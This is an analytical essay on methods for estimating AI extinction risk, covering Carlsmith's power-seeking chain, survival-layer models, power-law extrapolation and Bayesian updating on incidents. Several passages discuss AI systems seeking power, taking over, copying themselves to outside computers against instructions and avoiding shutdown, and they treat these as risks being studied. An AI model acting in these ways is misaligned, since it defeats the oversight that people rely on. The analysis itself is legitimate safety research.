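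A track record can help with only part of an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 20% chance that AI powerful enough to kill everyone arrives by 2050, and a 5% chance that it kills everyone if it arrives. The risk of extinction is then 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%. Given how badly superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, someone might reasonably raise the 20% to 60%, which would raise the risk to 3%. But nobody has a track record on questions like whether such an AI would kill everyone, so we can't tell whether the 5% should be 0.5% or 50%. Counting today's accidents won't settle it either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal observes that a trend in deaths from current AI would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but that people are worried about a later kind of AI, which the trend wouldn't describe.

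### When a range is enough

Someone who can't honestly choose between 0.1% and 10% can give the whole range, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. Public statements are often imprecise too. Hubinger's ">10%" covers everything from 10% to 100%, and the ">0%" that Shendruk lists for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rules out only 0%.

A wide range of probabilities can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a government thinks the chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people is between 0.1% and 10%, and a safeguard would halve it. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and the safeguard is worth half the probability times that amount, or between $5 billion and $500 billion. The safeguard is therefore worth buying if it costs less than $5 billion and not worth buying if it costs more than $500 billion. Between those prices,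 the government would need a narrower range to decide.

| Price of the safeguard | Worth buying if the probability is above | Decision for a range of 0.1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.02% | Buy |
| $100 billion | 2% | Unsettled |
| $1 trillion | 20% | Don't buy |

At $1 billion or $1 trillion, the exact probability within the range doesn't change the decision. At $100 billion it does, and the government can't settle the matter by picking the middle of the range, because there is more than one middle. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, which favours buying. But 1% is also in the middle, since it is ten times the bottom and a tenth of the top, and it favours not buying. A cautious government might use the top of the range and buy, but its attitude to risk would then have determined the decision. The gap between 0.1% and 10% can also matter more than the gap between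 30% and 70%. In the table, 0.1% and 10% lead to opposite decisions at $100 billion, while 30% and 70% lead to the same decision at all three prices.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". The second condition is much stricter, because in effect it rejects any policy that isn't helpful at the lowest estimate, however well it does at higher ones. The $1 billion safeguard is worth buying at any probability between 0.1% and 10%, but it would fail their test unless it had some other benefit, because it prevents almost nothing if the risk is close to zero. One commenter on their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

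The ends of a range are judgements too, and people will dispute them. Sometimes the dispute doesn't affect the decision. The government could lower the bottom of its range from 0.1% to 0.03% and still buy the $1 billion safeguard. But if it lowered the bottom to zero because some respectable expert thinks the danger is imaginary, it could no longer use the range to decide even that purchase.

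## From the probability of great harm to the probability of extinction

Most people find it easier to judge how likely a large AI disaster is than how likely extinction is, so they try to estimate the second from the first. They can break the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities, or they can draw a curve through the probabilities of smaller disasters and extend it to extinction. The arithmetic is easy, but both answers depend on what people assume about the gap between a very large disaster and the end of humanity.

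### Six steps to a catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to catastrophe into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. He gave each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

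| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
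| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fourth step in the table is a threshold of great harm, a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith gave this a probability of 13.5% and an existential catastrophe 5.1%, so by his estimates damage on this scale would have a 38% chance (0.4 × 0.95) of leading to existential catastrophe. He pointed out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far from the loss of all human power. But he thought the prospects of a world that had suffered this damage would be poor, because it would already have built dangerous systems, used them and failed to respond to earlier warnings.

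Unlike LEAP's threshold, Carlsmith's is based on the combined damage from many systems, specifies no minimum number of deaths, and covers only AI that seeks power because of its own faulty objectives. A terrorist attack planned with a chatbot's help would not count, however many people it killed.

The 5.1% also includes futures in which people survive under the permanent control of machines, so it is not a probability of extinction. Carlsmith lists mass killing as one way for AI systems to take power, but adds that they could rely mainly on peaceful means, such as selling valuable services. Extinction requires a seventh step, in which the AI kills everyone or lets everyone die, and he gives no number for it. If that step had a 50% probability, the chance of extinction by this route would be about 2.6%. If it had a 10% probability, the chance would be about 0.5%.

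In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can't explain the whole increase, because even if the first two steps were certain, the other four would give only 9.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later step or about routes outside the chain. He had warned from the start that the number was unstable. Using low and high values for each step, he got results from about 1% to about 40%.

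In May 2023 a group of superforecasters estimated probabilities for the same six steps. Their combined figures were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The first four multiply to 10.4%, fairly close to Carlsmith's 13.5% for great harm, meaning a trillion dollars of damage. The last two, which cover what would follow, multiply to 2%. Carlsmith's figure for those steps is 38%, almost twenty times as high.

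### Steps that depend on each other

The superforecasters' figures for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, but the same group gave 1% for the whole chain. This can happen when some people are pessimistic about every step and others about none, because group figures for separate steps don't show whether the same people are pessimistic each time.

A single person can make a similar mistake. Multiplying is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and Carlsmith worried that people find this hard to imagine. Suppose steps 4 and 5 both depend on how competent governments are. If governments are competent, each step has a 20% chance, and if they are incompetent, each has an 80% chance. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely will give each step 50% and multiply to get 25%. But step 4, a trillion dollars of damage, would be strong evidence of incompetence.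 Once it has happened, step 5 has a 68% chance, so the probability that both happen is 34%.

The number of steps can also bias the result. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so every extra step tends to lower the final probability. Carlsmith checked for this by redoing his estimate with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. He conceded that this was a weak test, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

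The estimate also depends on whether one lists the requirements for catastrophe or for safety. *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* argues that Carlsmith's framing leads readers to low estimates because it asks whether people will avoid a catastrophe, rather than whether they will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares made a similar objection. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, someone who gives each of them 80% will put catastrophe at 0.8⁵, or 33%. If safety requires five things to go right, and the same person gives each of those 80%, they will put safety at 33% and catastrophe at 67%. Neither list is the natural one, so it is worth trying both.

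The Alignment Newsletter describes a more specific objection to the fifth step. One critic of the report doubts that misaligned AI will ever do trillions of dollars of damage without causing an existential catastrophe, because the critic thinks the range of capability between the two is too narrow for AI to land in it in practice. If so, the fifth step is close to certain, and Carlsmith's other figures would put the probability of existential catastrophe at about 12.8%.

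Carlsmith finds it plausible that failures will become gradually more severe, with AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure before people contain them. Governments might then pass laws or ban some systems, much as nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors. These measures could fail if AI improved too quickly, or if careful developers lost out to careless ones. Still, his threshold adds up the damage from many systems, and widespread theft and sabotage could cause a trillion dollars of damage without any system being close to takeover, so the range is wider than the critic suggests.

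Finally, the chain leaves out other routes, such as human misuse, or someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in step 2. Carlsmith therefore describes estimates from his premises as lower bounds. Adding more factors to the same chain wouldn't fix this. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that multiplying the same factors for every route hides the differences between routes, since a misused system, for example, can do severe harm with little autonomy.

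### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask what could save humanity. They describe four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
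- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

The three philosophers treat these as layers of protection. Humanity survives if any one layer works, so the probability of destruction is the chance that all four fail, each conditional on the failure of the ones before. They calculate it for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
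|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer and by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. The paper calls the latter a difference in the chance of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. The paper also describes a hesitant pessimist who gives every layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, and puts this person's chance of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75⁴.

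Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the probability of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%", because every layer faces serious problems. For example, a ban would need the agreement of countries and companies that are racing one another, and oversight would have to keep working against ever more powerful systems. These are good reasons to reject the strong optimist's 90% for each layer, but they don't establish a 5% probability of destruction. Anyone who gives each layer a 53% chance of working gets a probability below 5%, and 80% for each gives 0.16%. The paper's arguments are too general to determine whether a layer deserves 50% or 80%.

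The moderate optimist's 6.25% and Carlsmith's 5.1% are similar numbers for different outcomes over different periods. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, while the moderate optimist's covers a few thousand years. A yearly risk of 0.01% would be barely noticeable by 2070, but over 3,000 years it adds up to 26%. The 6.25% is the probability that humanity is "destroyed", which includes not only extinction but also a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI governs but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom, which Carlsmith would probably count as a catastrophe.

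In a footnote to the preprint, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that readers who are more interested in disasters with millions of deaths can replace P(doom) with "P(gloom)". They would then have to estimate every layer again. For example, if people shut down a dangerous system after it had killed two million, oversight would have prevented extinction but not the disaster. The disaster might even make extinction less likely by leading to a ban, since Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of the most plausible routes to one.

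The philosopher Leonard Dung replied that the four layers may not cover every way to survive. Many superhuman AI systems with different goals might keep one another from taking over, even if people had neither aligned nor controlled them. Cappelen and colleagues had mentioned this case and classed it as an extreme form of oversight. Dung argued that this label doesn't help if nobody was thinking of such a stand-off when they estimated oversight's chance of success. He argued that adding a fifth layer called "anything else" doesn't help either, because people can't estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't imagined. If a stand-off had a 30% chance of saving humanity after the other layers failed, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25% to 4.4%.

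Dung therefore treats the survival method as an upper bound on the risk, since it leaves out ways to survive. Chains like Carlsmith's omit some of the ways people could die, so he treats them as a lower bound. He recommends calculating both, and if the lower bound is higher than the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This is a useful check if both calculations use the same outcome and date, but wrong input probabilities can make either bound invalid. For example, if Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth step should have been 5%, as the superforecasters thought, his chain doesn't support 5.1% as a lower bound.

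### Extending a curve

The other method needs no story about how AI takes over. Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer in the statistics of war, found that deadly conflicts of very different sizes follow a regular pattern called a power law:

Λ(x) = C × x^(−α)

Here Λ(x) is the expected number of events with at least x deaths in a given period, C is a constant, and α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Each tenfold increase in deaths multiplies the expected number of events by 10^(−α), whether from ten deaths to a hundred or from ten million to a hundred million. A small α means that large events are not much rarer than small ones.

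We can fit such a curve to two of LEAP's forecasts for 2050. The median expert gave 62% to an event with 50 deaths (or $100 billion of damage, which we can ignore for now) and 2% to the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people. These are probabilities of at least one event, so we first convert them into expected numbers. If events happen independently, the formula is Λ = −ln(1 − G), where G is the probability. This gives 0.97 events at the lower threshold and 0.0202 at the higher one. Then:

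α = log(0.97 ÷ 0.0202) ÷ log(820,000,000 ÷ 50) = 1.68 ÷ 7.21 ≈ 0.23

With this α, each tenfold increase in severity multiplies the expected number of events by about 0.59. Going from a tenth of humanity to all of it is one such increase, so the expected number of extinction events by 2050 is 0.0202 × 0.59 ≈ 0.012, or a 1.2% chance.

| Deaths | Expected events by 2050 | Probability of at least one |
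|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.97 | 62% (LEAP) |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 1 million | 0.10 | 9% |
| 820 million | 0.020 | 2% (LEAP) |
| 8.2 billion | 0.012 | 1.2% |

Only the two rows marked LEAP are forecasts. The rest come from assuming that a power law connects them and continues to the end.

### Comparison with wars and terrorism

Researchers have fitted power laws to real disasters, so we can check whether LEAP's slope is unusual. Many papers report the exponent for events of exactly size x, which is larger by one than the exponent for events of size x or more, so we subtract one from those in the table. The last column shows the probability that each α would imply for the death of a tenth of humanity, starting from the same 62% at 50 deaths.

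*Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) puts the exponent for whole wars between 0.5 and 0.7. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) uses 0.41 for wars and 0.5 for biological and chemical terrorism. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives 0.48 for a mix of disasters including floods, epidemics and transport accidents. For terrorism in general, *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) gives 1.4 for attacks with ten or more deaths, based on a record of 13,274 fatal attacks.

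| Events | α | Share that reach ten times the size | Implied chance of a tenth of humanity dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disasters, from LEAP's two forecasts | 0.23 | 59% | 2% |
| Wars, Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 0.41 | 39% | 0.1% |
| Mixed disasters | 0.48 | 33% | 0.03% |
| Biological and chemical terrorism | 0.5 | 32% | 0.02% |
| Wars, *Toward a Unified Understanding* | 0.5 to 0.7 | 20% to 32% | 0.001% to 0.02% |
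| All terrorism | 1.4 | 4% | 1 in 13 billion |

LEAP's experts expect a much flatter curve than any of these records suggests. If AI disasters resembled wars, their 2% estimate would be at least about twenty times too high. They may have good reasons to think AI disasters are different, but those reasons don't come from past disasters.

The records also differ so widely that the choice of comparison matters more than any detail of the fit. Even the unit of counting makes a difference, and an AI-caused war might count as one event or as thousands. *Toward a Unified Understanding* reports exponents of around 1.5 on the table's scale for single events within a war, far steeper than for whole wars, because adding up the deaths of an entire war produces much larger totals. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* reports mostly 1.5 to 2.5 for events in two recent wars, though with weak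 statistical support.

None of the records comes near extinction either. The 95 wars in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) range from 1,000 battle deaths to the 16.6 million of the Second World War. Killing everyone alive today would mean nearly 500 times as many deaths. A power law may also be the wrong curve. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) compared it with two alternatives, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, and could not determine from the data which fit best. Both alternatives eventually fall faster than a power law, so curves that give similar probabilities for ordinary attacks can give very different ones for the largest attacks.

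### Where the curve breaks

Some of the problems with the LEAP calculation have little effect on its estimate for extinction. For example, financial losses alone can meet the lower threshold, so the chance of 50 deaths must be below 62%. If it were 30%, α would fall from 0.23 to 0.17, but the chance of extinction would only rise from 1.2% to 1.3%. This is because the 2% chance of losing a tenth of humanity stays fixed, and extinction means only ten times as many deaths.

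That last step is the weakness, because a power law has no upper limit. The same curve gives a 0.7% chance that AI will kill 82 billion people by 2050, ten times the world's population. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) deal with this problem for wars by capping the death toll at the world's population. They found that the true average death toll of wars is considerably higher than the recorded average, so large wars still matter even with the cap.

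The probability of extinction depends on how we treat the part of the curve above 8.2 billion deaths, which is more deaths than there are people. We could count everything in that part as extinction, which gives a probability of 1.2%. We could also bend the curve so that it approaches 8.2 billion deaths without reaching it, which gives a probability of zero for killing literally everyone. LEAP's two forecasts are compatible with both choices.

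The curve also measures the wrong thing near the top. A disaster that kills 90% of humanity and one that kills everyone look almost identical on a scale of deaths, since 7.4 billion and 8.2 billion differ by only a ninth. With an α of 0.23, the first would have a 98% chance of becoming the second. The difference is much larger if we count survivors:

| Share killed | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
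| 10% | 820 million | 7.4 billion |
| 90% | 7.4 billion | 820 million |
| 99% | 8.1 billion | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.19 billion | 8.2 million |
| 99.99994% | nearly 8.2 billion | 5,000 |

After killing 90% of humanity, a disaster would have to cut the number of survivors tenfold about five more times to reach 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction. Each cut would probably be harder than the last, because the people still alive would be the most isolated, the best protected or the most resistant.

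The forecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to have taken this into account. For 2050, the AI experts' probability of extinction was 22% of their probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters' was 4%. The power law implies 59%. Applied to LEAP's 2%, the experts' ratio gives an extinction risk of 0.4% and the superforecasters' gives 0.08%, both well below the power law's 1.2%.

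### Why killing everyone is harder than killing many

*Extinction of the human species* explains that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone across all the environments people live in, leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or have children, and do so before humanity could learn enough to respond. The review finds that most of the dangers it covers could cause a global catastrophe but are unlikely to cause extinction on their own. In one model of a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, over five billion people die, mostly from famine, but billions survive.

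Disease best shows how hard it would be to kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that European diseases killed 98% of the Western Abenaki, a Native American people. The same death rate worldwide would leave 164 million survivors. Some diseases, such as untreated rabies, kill nearly everyone who catches them. Others, such as chickenpox, can infect over 95% of a population. No known disease does both, and even one that did, and killed everyone it infected, would spare up to 5% of humanity, or 410 million people. Natural selection also tends to work against this combination, because a germ that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread. Genetic engineering could remove this limit, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie don't rule out extinction from a designed pathogen.

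Humanity's long survival is further evidence that natural disasters are unlikely to kill everyone. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculate that if the natural risk of extinction were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. But advanced AI didn't exist during that time, so we can't use this record to put an upper limit on the risk from AI.

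Because of these obstacles, Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended their power law only to five billion deaths. They estimated a 0.0014% chance that a biological attack kills more people than that, then assumed that 10% of attacks that deadly would eventually lead to extinction. With one attack a year, the annual risk of extinction is about 1.4 in a million. They call this extrapolation naive, and their estimate is probably too high, because the formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, while by their count only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents killed anyone.

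The 10% is a guess, and another part of the same article shows how much such guesses matter. The article assumes that a pandemic that starts with an accident or misuse in research on dangerous pathogens has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. Other researchers had estimated that such a pandemic could kill up to 80 million people, or perhaps a billion. If the article's power law for terrorism applied here, a pandemic with at least 80 million deaths would have about a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, which is about a thousand times higher than the chance the article assumes.

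### When the largest disasters have their own causes

Extending a curve makes sense if small and large disasters come from the same process. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* argues that this is true of terrorism. It finds that one distribution fits both ordinary attacks and the deadliest ones, which most people regard as outliers of a different kind. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume the opposite about the largest wars. They expect that a war that killed more than five billion people would, unlike most wars, involve nuclear or contagious biological weapons.

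The largest AI disasters are more likely to resemble those wars. The infrastructure errors and cyberattacks that LEAP's forecasters mostly expected at the lower threshold could crash a train or shut down a hospital, but they wouldn't go on to kill the survivors. If AI accidents had the same α as terrorism, almost all of the 2% chance of a tenth of humanity dying would have to come from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, wars and takeovers. We could then learn almost nothing about that chance from the number of train crashes.

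Distance would also protect people less after a takeover. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises governments, says extinction is harder to bring about than people assume. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI with permanent control would be in "no hurry" and could take centuries to find the last survivors. It adds that past genocides show how easily those in control can kill a population, even with simple technology.

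This is a good answer only for disasters in which AI has already defeated humanity. A pandemic or nuclear war that AI helped to start would still face all the usual obstacles to causing extinction.

Splitting a probability of great harm by cause therefore helps in estimating the probability of extinction. Suppose LEAP's 2% consists of 1.5% for pandemics and wars and 0.5% for takeovers, and that the chance of killing everyone is 1% for a pandemic or war and 60% for a takeover. The risk of extinction is then 0.015% + 0.3%, or about 0.3%. Takeovers account for a quarter of the probability of great harm in this example, but about 95% of the risk of extinction.

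## How an incident should change an estimate

If most of the extinction risk comes from takeovers, an AI accident can change the estimate for a small disaster a great deal and the estimate for extinction hardly at all. Forecasters can work out the size of each change with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of the evidence if it is false.

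Suppose someone gives human extinction from AI a 5% chance. They think a certain kind of incident has a 40% chance of happening by 2030 if the world is headed for extinction, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the incident then happens, the likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds of extinction rise from 1:19 to 2:19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%.

How shocking the incident is matters only if it affects the ratio. If the incident had a 90% chance of happening either way, the ratio would be 1 and the credence would stay at 5%. LEAP's experts, for example, gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event with fifty deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Someone who thinks such an event is equally likely whether or not AI eventually kills everyone has no reason to change their extinction estimate when it happens, even if this makes them look complacent.

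### Quiet years count too

If the incident in the example doesn't happen by 2030, that is also evidence. The chance of no incident was 60% in a world headed for extinction and 80% otherwise, so the ratio is 0.75 and the credence falls from 5% to 3.8%. The incident had a 21% chance of happening, so the average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals the original one: 0.21 × 9.5% + 0.79 × 3.8% = 5%. Anyone who would raise their estimate after an incident must therefore lower it a little when none occurs. Someone who raises it after each incident but never lowers it will drift towards certainty of doom, whether or not the world is headed for extinction.

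The same balance limits how far people with very low estimates can expect to move. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone whose estimate is 0.1% would be inconsistent if they saw more than a 10% chance of their estimate later rising above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

Two incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise an estimate of 5% to about 17%, but only if the second is as informative as it would have been on its own. If both came from the same fault in the same model, the second adds almost no evidence.

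### Rates and shared causes

For a low threshold such as fifty deaths, an incident is a data point about how often these events happen. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a gamma distribution, which works as if the forecaster had already watched for some number of years and counted some number of events. Someone whose starting belief is worth one event in twenty years expects 1/20 = 0.05 events a year. If one event happens in the next year, the total is two events in 21 years, and the rate rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. After a quiet year it would fall to 1/21, or about 0.048. (The 2/21 matches the earlier example by coincidence. Here it is a number of events per year, while there it was a credence.)

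The chance of at least one event in the following ten years rises from 33% to 54%, allowing for uncertainty about the rate. The increase would be much smaller for someone with firmer beliefs. A starting belief equivalent to having seen ten events in 200 years also gives a rate of 0.05, but one more event raises it only to 11/201, or 0.055. Powerful AI has a short history, so it is hard to justify beliefs that firm. If the question is whether at least one such event will happen by 2050, the first one raises the probability to 100%.

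Nobody can count extinctions in this way. An incident can change the probability of extinction only by revealing something about a cause that the two disasters might share, such as whether AI systems act against their instructions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that advanced systems will do this persistently, whatever their developers try. Extinction has a 20% chance if they do and a 1.25% chance if they don't, which makes 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 5% overall. Now compare two pieces of news:

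| News in the next year | Yearly rate of events with fifty deaths | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A software error on an AI-run railway kills fifty people | 0.095 | 5% |
| An AI system copies itself to outside computers against instructions and hurts nobody | 0.048 | 9.3% |

The railway error is equally likely whether or not advanced systems will disobey, so it doesn't change the extinction estimate. If the second incident is three times as likely when they will disobey, it raises the chance of persistent disobedience from 20% to 43%, and the probability of extinction to 9.3%. It would probably also raise the estimated rate of deadly accidents somewhat, but the simple count in the middle column doesn't include that effect. A forecaster who extended a power law from small disasters to extinction would get both rows wrong, because that method raises the extinction estimate after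 the railway crash and lowers it after a year without deaths.

Even if an incident proved that advanced systems will disobey, this forecaster's estimate would rise only to 20%, since disobedient systems might still fail to kill everyone.

### When an incident makes disaster less likely

A warning shot is an incident that shows a danger is real before the danger does irreversible harm. It may also frighten governments into acting, in which case it can raise people's estimates of how dangerous the technology is while lowering the chance of disaster.

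A forecaster might think AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without added safeguards, and give a 10% chance to governments requiring safeguards that remove three-quarters of the risk. The overall probability is then 10% × (1 − 0.1 × 0.75), or about 9.3%. If an incident raises the first figure to 15% and the chance of safeguards to 80%, the overall probability drops to 15% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 6%, even though the technology now looks 50% more dangerous. If the incident had raised the chance of safeguards only to 30%, the overall probability would have risen to 11.6%. An increase to about 51% would have left it unchanged.

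This is consistent with Bayes' rule. In the hopeful case the likelihood ratio is below 1, because such incidents are more common in worlds where people take fright and survive than in worlds headed for catastrophe. A forecaster who believes this should therefore become slightly more worried when no warning shot comes.

The adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues ran in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, provides some evidence of the response effect. Six of the eleven people in the more worried group lowered their estimates of existential catastrophe during the project, and three of them attributed this to the reaction of governments and the public. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more achievable. Another went from 21% to 18% after deciding that the European Union and the United States would probably adopt useful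 regulation. The release of GPT-4 was a product launch rather than an incident, but the alarm it caused worked in the same way.

Participants in the project also considered "escalating warning shots", two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. When participants had about an hour for the question, the worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 17% if the events happened and 23% if they didn't. In a ten-minute version, it was 37% if they happened and 23% if they didn't. Perhaps people think first of the danger and only later of society's response, but with eleven people in the group the reversal could easily be noise. In the longer version, the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 1.3% if the events happened. They had expected AI to stay under control and society to react well to early signs of harm, and a second, deadlier event would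 count against both expectations.

Responses are also evidence, so they are easy to misread. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who becomes more worried after learning that the US government has passed strict AI rules. The forecaster may think the rules help, but also that the government would have passed them only if AI had become alarming.

### The disaster nobody could look back on

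Nobody can look back on human extinction the way people look back on a railway crash. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this leads people to underestimate natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The shadow in the title is the range of past events so destructive that, had they happened, nobody would be here to discover them.

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, an enormous eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets like ours, eruptions would hit 500 and people would survive on 50 of those, leaving 550 planets inhabited. Only 50 of these, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so for events that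 would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues wrote, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that this overlooks the evidence that survival provides. The example takes the 50% as given, but people estimating the danger don't know it. They have to consider how likely a long survival would be at each level of danger, and it is far more likely if eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this evidence for a low rate cancels out the bias from the missing eruptions, so the observed frequency over a long period is a fair guide to the true rate.

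Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and would have survived even if an eruption had killed everyone here. The Martian can treat humanity's survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare. A geologist on Earth has the same records and should draw the same conclusion. So Thomas thinks we can use our species' 200,000 years of survival to put an upper bound on the natural risk of extinction, without correcting for the anthropic shadow.

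The discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), a forum post about the paper, includes an even simpler case. Suppose you give equal credence to two hypotheses, one with a 50% risk of extinction in the first year and one with no risk. If you are still alive after that year, the likelihood ratio for the dangerous hypothesis is 0.5, and your credence in it falls from one-half to one-third. With the same probabilities, your credence that you live somewhere rainy would fall by the same amount after a dry year.

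A participant in the same discussion showed that a little of the anthropic shadow remains if there are several inhabited planets and one accepts a particular theory of how to reason about one's place among all observers. In a case with two planets, this left the credence in the dangerous hypothesis at 38.5% instead of 35.7%. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) accepts a much larger effect, which cuts the time the Earth can be expected to stay habitable by a factor of ten to a hundred, but even that leaves at least millions of years.

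Thomas's argument seems right to most kinds of methodical Bayesians because it relies only on the evidence people actually have. But a clean record on AI is still weak evidence, for more ordinary reasons. Four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the risk of extinction had been 1% each year, humanity would have had a 96% chance of surviving all four, compared with 100% if there had been no risk, so the likelihood ratio is 0.96. The record also covers only AI weaker than the AI most people fear.

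Near misses are more informative, and can be partly reassuring. Each one suggests that such events are common, but also, because we survived it, that they are less deadly than they might have been. If half of all such events killed everyone, humanity would have a 12.5% chance of surviving three. If 1% did, the chance would be 97%. Surviving three therefore favours the 1% hypothesis over the 50% one by a factor of nearly eight.

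### Looking for evidence that would settle the argument

If incidents are evidence, people who disagree about extinction should be able to name future events that would bring their views closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues designed their collaboration to find such events. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI, most of them researchers in the field. Over eight weeks the two groups debated online and in one-to-one video calls, and with the research team they came up with about 250 ideas. The team turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030.

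The debate changed the two groups' estimates little. The worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The report gives the forecasts of one typical pair, under the aliases Yael and Blake:

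| | Yael (worried) | Blake (sceptical) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 31.5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe if they do | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Catastrophe if they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% |
| Implied likelihood ratio if they do | 1.48 | 1.10 |

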